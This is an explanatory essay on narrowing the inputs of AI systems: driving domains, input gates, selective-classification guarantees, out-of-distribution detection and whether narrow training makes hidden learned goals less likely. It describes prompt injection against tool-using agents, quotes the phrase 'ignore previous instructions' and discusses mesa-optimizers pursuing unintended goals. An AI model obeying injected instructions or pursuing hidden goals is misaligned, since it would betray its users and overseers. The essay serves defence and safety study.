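# Restricting the input environment to keep AI tasks narrow

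## What it means to restrict an AI system's inputs

Input restriction means limiting what reaches an AI system to the kinds of situation, message or data that its developers built and tested it to handle. It is an alternative to changing the system itself. For example, if a driving system trained on dry city streets does not respond reliably to flood water, its developers can retrain it on real or simulated scenes of flooded roads, or they can leave it unchanged and keep its cars off roads that may flood.

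Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses a simulator to generate scenes that its cars seldom meet, such as flooded streets, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. It has also restricted where its cars drive. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the company responded the same day with weather controls and map changes that kept its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely, while it developed a permanent remedy. As a result, a passenger whose route ran along such a road in a storm had to travel some other way.

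### Basic terms

A narrow task is one whose inputs and required outputs vary so little that a developer can specify and test them in advance. Reading the postcode on an envelope is a narrow task, while answering whatever a customer writes is broad.

The input distribution is how often each kind of input reaches a system. A taxi in Phoenix and a taxi in Seattle may both meet rain, but in very different proportions, and a system that performs well on average in one city can do worse in the other for that reason alone. Distribution shift is a difference between training and use, either in the inputs or in their correct answers. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the standard definitions. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer:

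- In covariate shift the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and answers, p(y|x), stays the same. A vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night is their example.
- In label shift the answers change in frequency, p(y), while the inputs that go with each answer, p(x|y), look as they did before. A machine fault that becomes more common without changing its appearance would be a case.
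- In concept shift the inputs stay the same and p(y|x) changes. If a city changes the rule behind a road sign, the sign looks as it always did and the right response to it is new.

Restricting a system's inputs changes the input distribution, p(x). For example, barring a self-driving car from driving at night removes the shift from day to night. The ban does not help when a road sign's meaning changes but its appearance stays the same, because no check on the sign's appearance can detect the change.

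The permitted set consists of the inputs or conditions that a restriction lets through. For automated vehicles, engineers call it the operational design domain, a written description of the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the vehicle is meant. The gate is the check that decides whether a given input belongs to the permitted set. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) assigns this check to the architecture around a learned component, which has to ensure that the component receives only inputs from its defined domain. A gate can wrongly admit an input from outside the permitted set, leaving the system to work on material that nobody tested, or wrongly refuse one from inside it, denying the service to someone who could have had it.

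Even a perfect gate can admit inputs the model can't handle, because the permitted set is defined in writing, while the model's competence depends on its training data. Hodge and colleagues picture the two as nested regions within the real world. Their example is a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may have included too few examples for the model to learn it. The gate would correctly admit the rare sign even if the model couldn't recognize it.

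A fallback is what the system does when its permitted conditions end. Fraunhofer's *Narrow frame provides safety* describes a car that leaves its permitted domain, moves to a nearby roadside parking lot and waits for instructions. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, also allows for handing control back to a human driver. Some fallbacks are much harder than others. A mail server only has to refuse a message, but a moving car still has to deal with the road it is on. If heavy rain starts mid-trip, the car has to carry out its fallback in the very conditions its designers meant to exclude.

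Coverage is the share of real demand that falls in the permitted set and is served by the system. Suppose people in a city request 1,000 rides in a day, and 700 of the requests fall within a taxi service's area and hours. If the service completes 650 and wrongly turns away the other 50, its coverage is 65 percent.

### Three places where a restriction can act

The first way to restrict inputs is to control the surroundings. Fraunhofer gives the example of an automated parking feature that may run without a driver only on a geofenced campus, meaning inside a boundary drawn on a map. The site keeps most unusual scenes out of the cameras' view, without any check on each scene recorded. A factory or rail depot can also control how objects are arranged. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, lists the limits that experts set for photographs of a part: a range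 of brightness, a rotation of no more than 30 degrees either way, and a displacement of at most 5 millimetres. A fixed lamp and a bracket could largely keep photographs within those limits. Some writers call rebuilding the surroundings to suit a machine "envelopment".

A system can also restrict its inputs by checking each item as it arrives and admitting or refusing it. A mail server, for example, can check which internet domain is responsible for a message and reject mail that fails the check. Such checks often use an allowlist, a list of approved sources, formats or actions, and refuse everything else. The opposite approach, listing what is forbidden and admitting the rest, works poorly against anything new. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against filters that look for known bad phrases such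 as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the phrase in endless ways. An allowlist of senders avoids that problem, but it restricts only who may write, so an approved sender can still write anything.

Finally, the interface is the form an input must take. A booking page with a calendar and a menu of cities allows only a date and a city, while a free text box allows anything a person can type. Database programmers have long relied on this kind of restriction in parameterised queries. As David C explains, the visitor's text goes into a slot reserved for data, and the database can never interpret it as a command. A language model has no such slot. It predicts what comes next from a single sequence containing both its developer's instructions and a stranger's text, so an interface restriction has to remove the free text before the model reads it.

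*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how to restrict the inputs of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, browsers and files. The aim is to protect against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a naive design, one model opens every file and also sends the email, so instructions in a malicious file can make it send other documents to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and can return only yes or no. Ordinary software collects the files marked yes, and another copy of the model writes the email. Instructions hidden in a file can then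 affect only whether that file is counted as an invoice.

### Limiting what an input can cause

The invoice design combines two protections that are easy to confuse. The copy that sends the email has powerful tools, and it is protected by restricting its input to a yes or a no, which leaves no room for a hidden instruction. The copies that read the files can receive any text an attacker writes, but the user is protected because those copies have no tools, so a deceived copy can do very little.

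Limits on consequences come in many forms. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers' lies will succeed, so the company caps the refunds that any customer can get. David C relays a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer of software in the company's cars that checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

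These measures reduce the damage from a mistake but do not make the inputs more regular. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to John Doe. Before reading anything, the assistant fixes its plan to open the calendar and then email that one address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can still rewrite the body of the email. For the same reason, a fall in losses after a company introduces a refund cap is not evidence that the messages have become more regular or the model better at reading them.

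### The pull towards broader models

Restricting an AI system's inputs is a difficult choice because much of the demand is unpredictable. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that in driving, nobody can list every conceivable situation, even when the operating domain is defined in writing. Office work is also unpredictable, since people value an assistant largely because they can ask it for things its designers did not foresee.

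Rare inputs add to the pressure to use broader models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, and a component that only measures free space would let the car drive past. The system needs some general knowledge about fires to recognise that the car should take another route. Waymo gets this from a model trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. According to the company's later post, the industry began with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and Waymo has since consolidated them into fewer, larger models. Waymo has still kept its geographic limits, which shows that a developer can use a broad model and restrict its inputs.

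Hostile inputs have the same effect, because an attacker searches for whatever the gate fails to catch. OpenAI reports that as models became smarter, they followed crude planted instructions less often, and attackers turned to con artists' methods, such as plausible emails about reorganisations and compliance systems. Filtering out such messages is much the same problem as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it would need. A more knowledgeable model has a better chance of catching them. But a general-purpose agent also has more tools for an attacker to misuse, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that such agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. Their designs improve security by giving up the ability to perform arbitrary tasks.

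In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent that does everything. He argued that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs, so the system cannot perform a task that needs that information. A system can infer some of what it was not given, but no system could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Drexler also argued that abilities a task does not need use resources, so developers who optimise hard for the task will remove them. Separate components are also easier to test. In *Keep The Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, Anthony Aguirre similarly counts systems that are capable but narrow and very controllable among the least problematic kinds of AI.

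The argument from cost has held up less well than the argument from information. Developers found that a cheap way to get a good translator or coding assistant was to train one broad model and adapt it, and the adapted model keeps many abilities its job does not require. Drexler partly allowed for this, since he held that a system with a bounded task can have broad knowledge of the world. A service built on such a model is narrow mostly because of the gate, the interface and the limits on its tools. Training on narrower inputs might also make a learned optimizer less likely, meaning a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal goal, but this hope is more speculative.

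### Two questions, and the evidence that bears on them

Any restriction can be judged by how stable it makes the inputs and how much useful work it refuses. Either measure is easy to satisfy alone, because a gate that refuses everything makes the inputs perfectly stable, and one that admits everything refuses no work. A claim that a restricted system is safe therefore means little unless we know what share of the demand it serves.

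Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of these questions. Mathematical results establish what follows from stated assumptions about the inputs, but not whether a real gate meets those assumptions. Engineering specifications record the limits that designers chose and what the system should do when it reaches them, so they are evidence of intention rather than performance. Fleet statistics, such as crashes per million miles, measure how often things go wrong within the limits. Because every mile depends on both the limits and the driving software, it is hard to tell from these statistics how much each contributes.

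Incident reports prove that a particular failure can happen and often show how, but they don't measure how frequently it happens. Internet surveys count the domains that have adopted a standard for authenticating mail, which measures use directly but safety only indirectly. Controlled experiments come closest to isolating the effect of a restriction, because a researcher can run the same model on the same tasks with and without it. However, the researcher also chooses the tasks and attacks, which may differ from those of real users and attackers. Field studies, in which researchers observe machines at work on real sites, can reveal the labour people put into keeping the surroundings regular, which crash counts and adoption surveys leave out.

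## What the mathematics of restricted inputs guarantees

Developers can usually measure how often a model errs on inputs like its training data. They also want to know how often it will err in use, where the same inputs arrive in different proportions and new kinds appear. A short calculation links these two error rates and shows how much a gate can help.

### The basic bound

Write p(x) for the frequency of an input x in training and q(x) for its frequency in use. The calculation needs two assumptions:

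- The correct answer to each input is the same in use as in training.
- No permitted input is more than w times as frequent in use as in training, so q(x) ≤ w · p(x).

The training error is the sum of p(x) over the inputs that the model gets wrong. The error in use is the sum of q(x) over those same inputs, since neither the model nor the correct answers have changed. Because each q(x) is at most w times p(x), the sums obey the same inequality:

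error in use ≤ w × training error

Training error here means the error rate on new inputs that occur in the same proportions as in training. Developers estimate it on examples held out of training, because a model usually does better on the examples it learned from.

Suppose fog appears in 1% of a driving model's training images and 5% of the images it processes in use, so that w = 5. If the model gets one foggy image in ten wrong and makes no other errors, its error rate is 0.1% in training and 0.5% in use, five times as high. If all its errors were in clear weather instead, its error rate would be slightly lower in use than in training. A developer who knows only the overall training error rate has to allow for the fivefold increase.

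Now suppose that another 2% of real inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training, such as flooded roads. No value of w covers them, because p(x) is zero, and the model might get every one wrong. Without a gate, the bound is

2% + 5 × 0.1% = 2.5%

A perfect gate refuses the 2% of real inputs that are unfamiliar, so the system answers the other 98%. Errors on familiar inputs are still at most 0.5% of all real inputs, so they are at most 0.5% / 0.98, or about 0.51%, of the system's answers. Refusing 2% of inputs therefore cuts the error bound to about a fifth of what it was without the gate.

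A stricter gate can also reduce w. If it rejected foggy images as well, the system would answer only the 93% of inputs that show clear weather. If the mix of clear-weather scenes is the same as in training, w would fall to about 1.01 and the bound to about 0.1%.

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that w, the true ratio between the two frequencies, is typically unknown, and that corrections based on an estimate of it can be fragile even when the shift seems minor. The problem is worst for inputs that are rare in training, because a few more or fewer examples can change the estimate severalfold.

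### What the bound leaves out

The bound fails if correct answers change while the inputs look the same. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) assume in *Beyond Perturbations* that this does not happen, and give detecting illegal images as a case where the assumption is reasonable. They explain that under US law an image's legality depends only on the image, so the correct answer stays the same until the law changes. If the correct answer has changed for 1% of permitted inputs, the model may be wrong on that entire 1%, and the bound in the example rises from 0.51% to 1.51%.

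A model can also have a low average error rate and still fail on every input of some rare kind. Suppose one permitted image in 100,000 shows an overturned lorry, and the model misses every one. These failures add only 0.001 percentage points to the error rate, and a test on 3,000 random images has about a 3% chance of including even one such lorry.

Statisticians have a simple rule for estimating how high a failure rate could be when no failures have occurred in n independent trials. If each trial fails with probability r, the chance of no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

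*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* derives a limit of two failures per 10,000 flights for the learned component of an aircraft braking aid that has to detect No Entry signs at airports. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with flight tests alone would take 15,000 flights without a failure. The flights would also have to resemble real use, because taxiing past the same sign 15,000 times in the same light would be much weaker evidence.

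Adversaries are a more serious problem because they choose how often each input arrives. A model with a training error of 0.1% fails on some permitted inputs, and an attacker who finds one can send only that input, making the error rate on the attacker's inputs 100%. The bound gives the same result, because restricting traffic to the failing 0.1% makes those inputs 1,000 times as frequent, and 1,000 × 0.1% is 100%. If the model is fixed and deterministic, the attacker can repeat the failure every time, because the same input always produces the same response.

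Restricting inputs protects against an attacker only if it removes every input that makes the model fail or makes those inputs too hard to find or send. For example, an attacker who can pass a mail server's sender check needs only one message that works, so halving the model's average error may make no difference to them.

### Gates that make mistakes

Real gates make some false acceptances and false refusals. The table applies both kinds of error to the earlier example, in which 2% of real inputs are unfamiliar and at most 0.5% are familiar but wrongly answered.

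| Gate | Unfamiliar inputs admitted | Familiar inputs refused | Real inputs answered | Bound on error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0.51% |
| Moderate | 10% | 5% | 93.3% | 0.75% |
| Strict | 1% | 30% | 68.6% | 0.76% |

The strict gate keeps out nearly all unfamiliar inputs, but its bound is no better than the moderate gate's because the familiar inputs it rejects may all be ones the model would have got right. In that case, all the errors on familiar inputs remain, spread over fewer answers. If the rejections fell evenly on inputs the model would get right and inputs it would get wrong, the figure would be about 0.54% for the strict gate and 0.72% for the moderate one. To do better than that, a gate has to pick out the inputs the model is likely to get wrong.

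False refusals can also become more common in use. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if familiar inputs are at most w times as frequent in use as in training, the share of real inputs that are familiar but refused is at most w times the refusal rate in training. With w = 5, a gate that refuses 1% of inputs in testing could refuse familiar inputs amounting to 5% of all real inputs. The people refused may be those who were scarce in the training data. The paper cites commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. In such cases it advises collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all, because uneven refusals can themselves do harm.

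Many gates give each input a score and admit those above a threshold. Moving the threshold traces a curve of error against coverage, which here means the share of inputs the system answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the best possible curve for a given model. If the model is right on 90% of inputs and the gate ranks every right answer above every wrong one, the system can answer 90% of inputs without error. At 95% coverage, 5 of every 95 answers must be wrong, an error rate of about 5.3%.

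Real systems fall short of this curve. Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall into five parts:

- Some inputs do not determine the answer, so any model will sometimes be wrong.
- The model may be too simple for the task.
- The score may rank wrong answers above right ones.
- The developer has limited data for setting the threshold and measuring the result.
- A remainder covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

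Calibration, a common attempt to improve the score, adjusts a model's stated confidence so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual methods do little to close the gap, because they rescale the scores without changing their order, so a confidently wrong answer keeps its high rank.

### Classifiers that may abstain

The best threshold depends on the relative costs of a mistake and a refusal. C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule in early work on character recognition. Under this rule, as stated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), a system should refuse an input when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of refusing. If a mistake costs $100 and asking a person costs $2, the system should refuse whenever its chance of error is above 2%.

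Franc and colleagues prove that two other goals lead to the same kind of rule. One is to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping errors below a target, and the other is to make as few errors as possible while answering a required share of inputs. In both cases, the best system refuses inputs whose expected loss is above a threshold, and it may choose at random for inputs exactly at the threshold. Chow's rule assumes that the developer knows how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input, but estimates of this are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

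El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, do not need probabilities. They assume that the correct answers follow some rule from a known class and that the training labels contain no mistakes. Their system keeps every rule that fits all the training examples and answers only on inputs where those rules agree.

For example, suppose the correct rule is to brake when an obstacle is nearer than some fixed distance, and the training examples show braking at 20 metres and no braking at 30. Every cut-off between 20 and 30 metres fits these examples. The system therefore brakes at 20 metres or less, does not brake at 30 or more, and gives no answer in between. Its answers are never wrong, because the correct rule is one of those that fit.

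El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more inputs. If the class of rules is finite, the share of inputs refused shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. Infinite classes have no such guarantee in general. Even for linear classifiers, which divide inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero error has to refuse everything. For milder distributions, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, there are again guarantees on the share of inputs answered.

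The guarantee of zero error applies to each input separately, so it holds under distribution shift and when an adversary chooses the inputs. Only the coverage depends on which inputs arrive. But the guarantee relies heavily on its assumptions. A single mislabelled example can eliminate the correct rule, and the remaining rules may then all agree on a wrong answer.

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) relaxed those assumptions in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. They showed that a learner can match the best rule in its class, which may make errors, by refusing to answer inputs in a region that shrinks as data accumulate. The exact strategy is hard to compute, so they used an approximation. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts with an existing classifier and uses labelled examples to choose which inputs it should answer, so that the error rate on those inputs stays below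 a target with high probability. This guarantee requires the examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues dropped the requirement that inputs in use resemble the training inputs. Their learner takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from use. An adversary may have chosen the unlabelled inputs with full knowledge of the model. The learner returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to trust that classifier.

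The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for another rule in the same class that agrees with the classifier on the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. This works because, if the classifier were wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the correct rule would still meet the search criteria.

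The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. With n training examples and n new inputs, define

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier gives wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of the new inputs. The gate also refuses at most a fraction ε of the genuine inputs that the adversary started from.

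For a simple class with d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 5%, ε is about 2%. That allows about 20,000 wrong answers in a million, which is poor protection if one successful attack is enough. The paper also proves that the error and refusals together cannot, in general, fall faster than √(d/n), so halving them takes about four times as much data. In ordinary learning without distribution shift, the error falls in proportion to 1/n.

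The algorithm needs a batch of new inputs because a failing input that looks ordinary alone may look suspicious when repeats of it form a dense cluster. The paper suggests that a detector of offensive images could run daily and flag refused images for inspection. Daily batches would not work for a car deciding whether to brake, because it must decide immediately. In a small experiment, a version of the algorithm trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capitals achieved high accuracy and refused mostly capitals.

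The theorem limits how often the system refuses genuine training-like inputs, but it does not guarantee that the system will answer most inputs after a large shift. If no input in use resembles the training data, the system may refuse them all. The main theorem also assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors. If the best rule has an error rate of η, the paper shows that no learner can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below the order of √η. For η = 0.1%, √η is about 3%.

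Rejectron also must find the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset, which can be very hard to compute even for simple classes of rules. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete, efficient algorithms in this setting for several basic classes, including linear classifiers, but they need assumptions about the training distribution.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies a coarser gate, which accepts or refuses the whole batch. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient method for judging whole batches can be converted into one for judging single inputs, even though judging batches seems easier. For linear classifiers, both tasks are at least as hard as a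 learning problem that had long lacked an efficient solution when they wrote. The difficulty disappears if the learner can obtain the correct answers to inputs of its own choosing before it sees the test batch.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the guarantee to tasks such as driving, where each action affects which inputs come next. Their learner has full records of an expert in the training environment and recordings from the new environment that omit the expert's actions, such as dashcam footage without steering commands. It follows one policy that fits the full records, compares it at each step with a small set of others that fit equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. It rarely stops in the training environment and, until it stops in the new one, performs almost as well as the expert.

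Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a car trained only on dry, sunny roads that pulls over safely when it meets a blizzard. But their guarantee counts only losses from before the car starts to pull over, so it does not cover that manoeuvre. The learner would also need to have recordings of experts driving in blizzards before it meets one.

### When a gate can recognise unfamiliar inputs

A gate that learns from familiar examples has to recognise unfamiliar inputs without having seen any. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the best performance available in its class of rules as the number of familiar examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a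 stated family.

If the family contains every possible mixture, detection is provably not learnable for any non-trivial class of rules, because the inputs to admit and the inputs to refuse can overlap. For example, a camera image of deep flood water can be identical to one of a wet road. Admitting such images causes errors in floods, but refusing them denies service on wet roads. The better choice depends partly on how common floods are, which can't be learned from training data without floods.

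Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and unfamiliar inputs may lie in those gaps. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable across all cases without overlap if the class of detection rules has a finite VC dimension and there is no limit on how many inputs its rules can accept. For standard fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable across all these cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

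This is an argument for menus over free text, though having a finite number of possible inputs does not help much by itself. The number of possible digital photographs of a fixed size is also finite, but there are far too many to learn case by case.

The positive results need narrower assumptions. When there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule can come close to the best performance both at classifying familiar inputs and at catching every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration. This condition can hold when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

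*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more favourable results by relaxing the definition of success. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability allows the amount to differ between cases. Several impossibility results become positive under the non-uniform definition, though a developer may still not know in advance how much data a particular case needs.

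These limits apply to gates that learn which inputs are familiar. A geofence needs no training because it compares a car's position with a map. It can be almost exact, but it still admits any unfamiliar scene inside the boundary.

### Exact and statistical guarantees

An exact guarantee holds for every input in a stated domain, while a statistical guarantee limits the error rate on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and usually holds only with a stated probability.

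A booking page with menus of 50 cities and 365 dates allows 18,250 combinations, so a developer can check a fixed, deterministic model's response to each. If all the responses are correct, an attacker who can use only the menus cannot make the model fail. If the page accepts free text instead, the developer can test only a sample. Even if 18,250 random requests produced no failures, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.016%, and an attacker could search for the requests that fail.

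Exact guarantees can also come from proof. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies gates that decide which changes an AI system may make to itself, a problem similar in form to admitting inputs. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features a statistical gate uses, the gate can avoid accepting unsafe changes only by rejecting every change. A verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe is not subject to this limit. In a test on GPT-2, an early language model, such a verifier accepted about 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, although this result relied on estimated constants. Proof also requires a precise definition of "safe", which is much harder to write for a street scene than for a date field.

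Statistical guarantees cover many more tasks but are easier to misuse. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops a certificate that covers several quantities at once. According to the paper, earlier methods control the error for a single target fixed in advance. If a developer tries twenty thresholds on the same data and reports the best, a confidence level calculated for one threshold no longer applies.

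An exact guarantee covers only the inputs in its domain. If a software fault lets a visitor type free text into the booking page's city field, the 18,250 checks give no information about how the model will respond.

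## Whether narrower inputs make hidden goals less likely

The guarantees in the previous section count a model's errors regardless of cause. One possible cause is a hidden goal, an aim the model pursues that its developers did not intend and its behaviour in training did not reveal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggests that training AI systems on highly restricted tasks might make such goals less likely.

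### Why varied tasks favour search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally, regardless of what its behaviour achieves. A route planner therefore counts, but a bottle cap does not, even though its designer searched for a shape that would hold water in. Training is also a kind of optimizer, because it adjusts a model's parameters to improve the model's score. When training produces a learned optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

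A learned optimizer's goal can differ from the one its developers trained it on. Suppose they reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek red things instead of doors. It would score as well as one that seeks doors until someone put it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

Some tasks hardly benefit from search. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a program trained on it doesn't need to look ahead. Chess has far too many positions for a few rules to be enough. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that search is most useful when situations are varied, because a model that searches can work out a response to the situation it faces, instead of relying on responses learned in training that must work in every situation. If so, restricting the training tasks should make search less useful and learned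 optimizers rarer.

### A simple model of the trade-off

The paper illustrates this with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits in total. Producing a model that can do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of those bits. Training spends the rest on preparing responses in advance, and has to divide it among all N situations. At run time, the model can apply its x bits entirely to the situation it is in. The total for each situation is therefore

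(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training finds the x that maximizes this total. The paper does not specify f, but f(x) = x² is a convenient example. The slope of the total is then 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2, so halving the number of situations, N, halves the amount of search, x.

This holds only while training has enough resources for the search. Since x² cannot exceed P, the formula x = N/2 applies up to N = 2√P, and beyond that x stays at √P. The table shows the results for P = 10,000.

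| Situations (N) | Search at run time (x) | Bits prepared in advance per situation | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Cutting a task from 1,000 situations to 500 would not change the amount of search. A restriction helps only when it brings the number below 200.

The choice of f also matters. Suppose any search requires a fixed 2,500 bits in addition to x². For fewer than 100 situations, the best amount of search is then zero, so a tight restriction would eliminate search instead of just reducing it. A fixed requirement like this is plausible, because training improves a model in small steps and, as Hubinger and colleagues note, much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance.

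The paper presents this as a toy model and gives no measured values for P, N or f. It assumes that situations have nothing in common, although braking for a cyclist is much like braking for a pedestrian. It also assumes that the amount of optimization needed to produce a model that searches does not depend on N. Because x measures only how much a model searches, the formula does not show whether the model is searching for the right thing.

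Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case where narrow training could fail to prevent search. If a model is trained on a single long, complicated maze, a list of every turn might take more space than a general procedure for solving mazes. If training favours compact programs, it could produce the general solver even though the input never varies.

The content of the inputs may matter as well as their variety. People pursue goals, so a model that predicts their behaviour may need to learn to reason about goals, and it could reuse that ability to pursue its own. By this argument, a model that inspects machine parts is less likely to become a learned optimizer than one that answers letters, even if their inputs are equally varied.

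### Many bounded services

Restricting tasks would have little appeal if it meant giving up most of what AI could do. Hubinger and colleagues therefore point to Drexler's proposal for a collection of bounded services that together cover a broad range of tasks. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can take on new tasks without any single service having to perform them all. The collection can also supply agents, but progress does not depend on them.

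In the simple model, splitting the task with 200 situations among ten services with 20 situations each reduces the best amount of search in each service from 100 bits to 10. But if the ten services have to share the original training budget, the total for each situation falls from 100 bits to 55, because a single agent can use the same search ability in all 200 situations. To get back to 100, the services would need 19,000 bits of training between them, nearly twice as much as the single agent. A developer competing on cost would therefore have a reason to build the single agent.

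Hubinger and colleagues note that bounded services could still contain learned optimizers, whether a service performs a final task or develops other services. The second case seems more worrying, since developing services for many purposes is itself a varied task. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study.

The two proposals are also in tension. Drexler allows a bounded service to have broad knowledge, which can come from very broad training, as in his example of translation systems trained on open-ended text. But the argument about search concerns the inputs a model is trained on, and those are very varied for such a system, even though its job is narrow.

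### Experiments on the variety of training tasks

This section has so far given only arguments. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled experiment on a related question, whether the number of training tasks determines if a model recalls stored answers or applies a general method.

Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The model, a small transformer of the kind used for language, received up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise. It had to predict each sum from the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of hidden lists used in training but kept total training at 128 million sequences. They then tested the model on lists not used in training.

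The researchers compared the model's predictions with those of two ideal methods. The memorizing method averages the lists of weights used in training, counting a list more the better it fits the examples, and gets the best possible score on the training tasks. The general method, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples alone and is best for new lists.

With up to about 64 training lists, the model matched the memorizing method and did badly on new lists. With more lists, it moved towards the general method. The researchers then gave the model more examples of each list, expecting this to encourage memorization, and it did up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Above that threshold, extra training brought the model closer to the general method, even though memorizing would have given a better training score.

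This supports part of the argument, since narrow training produced recall and varied training produced a general method. But estimating eight weights is very different from pursuing a goal in the world. The result also fits the simple model poorly. Under that model, training should settle on whatever scores best, but here the general method persisted despite scoring worse. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear how to divide language data into tasks, so the threshold can't be converted into a rule for training a chatbot.

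Later work has confirmed the pattern but complicated the explanation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in all its settings, including predicting draws of balls from urns. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduced the shift in a theoretical model, where the error on new tasks rose during training with few tasks and fell steadily with many.

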